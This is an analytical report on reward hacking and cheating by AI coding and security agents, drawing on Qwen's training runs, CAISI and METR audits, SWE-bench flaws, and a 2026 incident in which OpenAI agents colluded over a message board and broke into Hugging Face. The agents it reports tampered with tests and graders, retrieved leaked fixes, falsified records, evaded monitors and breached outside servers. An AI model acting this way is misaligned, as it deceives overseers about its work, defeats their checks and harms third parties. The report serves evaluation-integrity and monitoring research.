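In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew where the flaw was because they had planted it or searched for it. Developers who train agents on thousands of real tasks often learn of a flaw only after an agent has exploited it. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's language model team, Qwen, describes the flaws it found while training coding agents and how it responded.

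### Instructions and tests that do not match

The Qwen team builds training tasks automatically from GitHub, where programmers share code and propose changes to it. A suitable change comes with a description of the problem, code that fixes it and new tests. The team's software undoes the fix, gives the agent the description as its instructions and uses the tests as the verifier. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

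Meeting that requirement shows that the tests can distinguish one broken version from one working version, but not that they check what the instructions ask for. The programmers may have settled important details in a private chat that the agent never sees. So the Qwen team separately judges whether a task's instructions are clear enough to act on and whether its tests match them. Some instructions were only a few words long. Some tests checked an unrelated feature, and others required output containing a spelling mistake from the original code.

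Unclear instructions are a case of specification ambiguity. A mismatch between instructions and tests can cause both false acceptances and false rejections.

The team had an AI judge explore each task's code, run commands and answer both questions. Against human labels, the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 91 and 95 out of 100 on clarity but only between 75 and 81 on whether the tests matched. To answer this harder question, the judge has to work out what the tests cover, and it did best when it could also see the official fix.

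Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a developer who keeps the tasks that seem hardest for training may be collecting broken ones. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

### Shortcuts in Qwen's training runs

The team also examined how its agents got their passes. It had already deleted any repository history later than the task and cut off the internet where the task didn't need it. An automated review then labelled suspect behaviour in the agents' runs:

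| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Writing the fix with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
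| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |

The Qwen team infers that its precautions had made tampering less rewarding, but that retrieving a solution was still rewarded. This is plausible, but the pass rates can't establish it. Agents may tamper mostly when they are already failing. If tampering raised their chance of passing from 10% to 47%, it would still look counterproductive in this table. Retrieval may look effective because existing solutions are easiest to find for easy, well-known bugs. The table also pools all tasks, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task.

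Retrieved solutions accounted for only about 5% of all passes here. After one training run without further safeguards, however, 28.57% of the model's attempts on three versions of SWE-bench passed the tests with the help of a suspected shortcut.

The team's remedy was a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt, including commands, network use and edited files. It looks for a list of risky patterns, such as searching for the original GitHub change, and the agent loses reward when it finds one. At intervals during training, an AI reviewer reads recent attempts and adds new shortcuts to the list. The averages over the three benchmarks were as follows, with the first row calculated from the other two:

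| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Passes with a suspected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passes without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |

A developer who looked only at the test results would have picked the model trained without the monitor, although 42% of its passes involved a suspected shortcut, compared with about 1% for the model trained with it.

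The paper's introduction attributes the drop to 0.56% to both the task filter and the monitor, while its results table attributes it to the monitor alone, so the filter's contribution is unclear. A bigger problem is that the same monitor supplied the penalty in training and counted the shortcuts afterwards. An agent trained this way learns to avoid what the monitor detects, which it can do by cheating in ways the monitor misses. The true rate could therefore be well above 0.56%.

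The rise in passes without a suspected shortcut, from 40% to 61%, is more encouraging. If the agent had only lost its shortcuts and failed those tasks instead, this figure would not have risen. But these passes include any that used shortcuts the monitor missed, so someone would have to independently audit a sample to know how much of the gain is real.

### Whether a fixed verifier can last

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as agents become more capable, so developers must keep rebuilding the verifier. The team's best evidence comes from the training run without the monitor. Late in that run, the test pass rate stayed high while passes without a suspected shortcut fell sharply, much as correctness fell in the experiments of Moya and colleagues.

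Similarly, when an AI judge scored web designs from screenshots and source code, the model learned to write longer and longer code. The team replaced it with a judge that scores recordings of software clicking and typing its way through each page. Code length then stayed stable, and test scores were higher.

Two fixed verifiers failed, but it is less clear that constant updating would solve the problem. The monitoring experiment compares an updated monitor only with no monitor, so a monitor with a fixed list might have done nearly as well. The judge that evaluates pages in use also lasted a whole training run without being rebuilt, apparently because it measured something closer to what people wanted.

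The paper's theoretical support is weaker. It cites Skalse and colleagues for the view that hacking is inevitable, but their theorem doesn't show that training will lead to it. It also cites Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every other program, whether what it computes has a given nontrivial property. But a verifier doesn't have to decide every case, because it can reject whatever the agent fails to prove. Freivalds' check, for instance, is fixed and still works against every agent.

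The claim is much more convincing for ordinary programming, where nobody has written down the full intent. In that setting, it is consistent with the audits in which attackers kept finding new exploits after each repair.

Revising a verifier can also make it worse. For tasks that required a whole program, the Qwen team used an AI agent as the evaluator. Early versions read the code without running it, and some repaired the program's bugs before grading it or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%. When the team added still more rules, the share fell to 59.6%.

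### Cheating in public evaluations

CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, built an AI tool to search its old evaluation logs for cheating. People checked each successful case the tool reported. In their overview, Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, in which an agent finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a gap in the scoring.

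Agents rarely looked up answers or gamed the grader. On Cybench, GPT-5 and o3 found answers in write-ups that people had posted online, which accounts for the 0.3% that Kouremetis cited. On SWE-bench Verified, agents passed by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs, and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. In one case of gaming, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it switched off the check instead. The highest rate was 4.8%, on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a known weakness. Some agents instead overloaded the server until it stopped responding, which the grader counted as a successful attack.

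Failed attempts were much more common. Every model in CAISI's Cybench results tried to guess an answer on at least one task, and none of the guesses was right. Agents also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the grader restores the original tests before scoring. The low rates therefore depend on the graders as well as the agents. They can't be used to rank models, because they are lower bounds from logs that CAISI had collected for other purposes, with different models on different benchmarks.

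Answers on the open internet may affect results much more than these rates suggest. NIST mentions that performance dropped by about 15% when the company Scale AI blocked its agents' access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many public benchmarks.

When a model cheats more, the result can depend largely on how evaluators count the cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

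### Leaked fixes and faulty tests on SWE-bench

The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of open coding models, first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified and later corrected it to 76.2%. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, they had used an outdated test environment in which the model could read the repository's later history, including the official fixes. The difference is 26 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The model may have copied more than 26 fixes, since it could have solved some of the copied problems on its own once the leak was closed.

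The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on sequences of changes from code repositories, followed by reinforcement learning with test results as the reward. Either could make a model more inclined to look through a project's history, but one can't tell from a corrected score whether either did. The leak is easy to prevent. The research group Epoch AI deletes all later history and blocks network access when it runs the benchmark, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

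SWE-bench Verified also rejects a good deal of correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the instructions, so a correct program without it crashed the tests, just as the sorting function called `order_numbers` did. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the instructions left out.

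These faults affect 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. But the audit provides little evidence about wrong solutions that the tests accept, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 tended to fail, and overly lenient tests would mostly be among the problems it passed.

Tests that reject correct work can still favour an agent that has seen the answers. If they reject most honest solutions, a pass is evidence that the agent already knew what they required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the instructions don't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also questioned models from three companies, and each could reproduce an official fix or the exact wording of a problem.

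OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. This time the faults included lenient tests. Human reviewers gave incomplete test coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents. The best pass rate was by then 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps with an incomplete fix, a lucky guess or a remembered answer.

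### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. Two fuller accounts followed on August 26. One was OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research.

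The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked in the specified way. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. It had also switched off some of its public products' safeguards to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

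Some agents with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another through a shared service. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking anything. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. So they spent days trying to make a false solution look genuine by replacing the target software, interfering with the grading or falsifying the records of their actions. This effort led to the break-in, which did not improve their scores.

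The accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a primary motive, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the grader worked. The second explanation fits the order of events better, since most of the agents already had their flags. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents did want solutions to particular tasks. The investigators' evidence is weakened because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

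The incident means the threat model has to account for an answer key, or a description of the grader, that may be stored outside the test environment. Removing the answers from the agent's workspace is not enough if another company's server holds a copy and the agent can find a way out. A designer should therefore list every place that holds such information and assume that the software confining the agent can fail. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a smaller case in which a model, given a task that was accidentally impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

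A limit on attempts is also less effective when agents can communicate. Some agents deliberately ruined their own runs to gather information about the grader for the others, so the group could learn far more than any one agent could within its own limit.

The agents' false belief about the grader was also a factor, because it led them to pass over an easy cheat that would have worked and pursue a far more damaging one. A stricter grader would have been harmless if the agents had had an acceptable way to stop, so this case is not a good reason to use weak graders. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

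Counting accepted errors would miss this incident because the break-in produced none. Detecting what agents do to other people's systems requires monitoring the agents' actions as well as their results.

### Rates, causes and unnoticed cases

Of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined it, while a few refused and called it unethical. This percentage does not show how likely such agents are to attack a company, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the investigators selected transcripts from those that used the board. Dividing 700 by the total number launched would not give a useful rate either, because many agents had solvable tasks or never found the board.

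Case reports also lack controls. The agents had impossible tasks, reduced safeguards, a shared service and very large reasoning budgets, and earlier training had rewarded some of them for probing their environment. Any of these may have been essential, and finding out would require changing one at a time. OpenAI has since tested models on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold, but the test doesn't show which change was responsible.

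Published cases exclude any that nobody noticed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July were unaware of it. OpenAI was not running its monitors for agents' reasoning on these evaluations, although it says they would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Another company may notice that it has been attacked, but there is no such victim when an agent copies an answer or gets past a weak test, so published cases probably overrepresent the conspicuous ones.

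Even a well-documented case can be falsely reassuring. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour. METR said it would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Less than two weeks after METR published this, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol were on the message board, in evaluations that OpenAI's monitors did not cover.
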